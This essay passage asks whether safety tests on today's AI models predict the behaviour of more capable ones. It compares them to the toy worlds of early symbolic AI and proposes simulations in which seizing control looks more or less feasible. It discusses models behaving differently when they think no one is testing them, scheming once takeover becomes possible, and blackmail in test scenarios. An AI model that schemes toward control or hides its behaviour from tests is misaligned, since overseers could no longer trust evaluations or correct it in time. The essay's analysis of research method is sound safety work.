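This is a safe rule about AI risk only if today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for results to carry over. The tests also have to show what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, and there is already reason to doubt that they do. Above all, people have to discover mistakes while they can still correct them. Collier reports that most researchers in the field expect enough continuity to do useful work now at an acceptably low risk. If they are wrong, people who wait for test results before acting will act too late.

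Another reader could draw the opposite lesson and distrust tests on weak systems, because toy worlds misled the researchers who relied on them. Minsky, whose laboratory at MIT built some of those worlds, wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that a rule may seem quite general inside a toy domain, but more and more exceptions turn up as the domain gets broader. SHRDLU's table of blocks had left out the things that later caused trouble. Tests on language models leave out a real opportunity to take control and keep it, which could matter just as much. Harms thinks the first AI with such an opportunity might also be the first to put much effort into scheming, though he considers this a hard call.

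This lesson supports MIRI's confidence only if AI behaves much worse once it has that opportunity. The failure of toy worlds shows that behaviour may change, but not in which direction. A test that leaves a model few options besides blackmail is also a toy world, and could make the model look more dangerous than it is. Someone who discards the tests has only theory left, and theory misled symbolic AI's researchers too. For example, Lenat and Feigenbaum based their estimate of a million frames on reasoning about how much people know.

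Today's equivalent of enlarging SHRDLU's world step by step is to run the same safety test on increasingly capable models and follow the trend. Højmark and colleagues did this on a small scale with successive versions of o3. A trend is better evidence than one result, whether it is good or bad. But the trend could break when a model becomes able to win, and Harms's argument gives a reason to expect a break at that point.

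Researchers can partly check for this by putting a model in simulations where seizing control looks hopeless, then possible, then almost certain, and recording whether its behaviour changes. If it behaved well throughout, Harms's explanation for the good behaviour of weak models would become less convincing. If it misbehaved more as its chances improved, good results from weak models would mean very little. The experiment works only if the model believes the simulation is real, and convincing it will get harder as models get better at recognizing tests.
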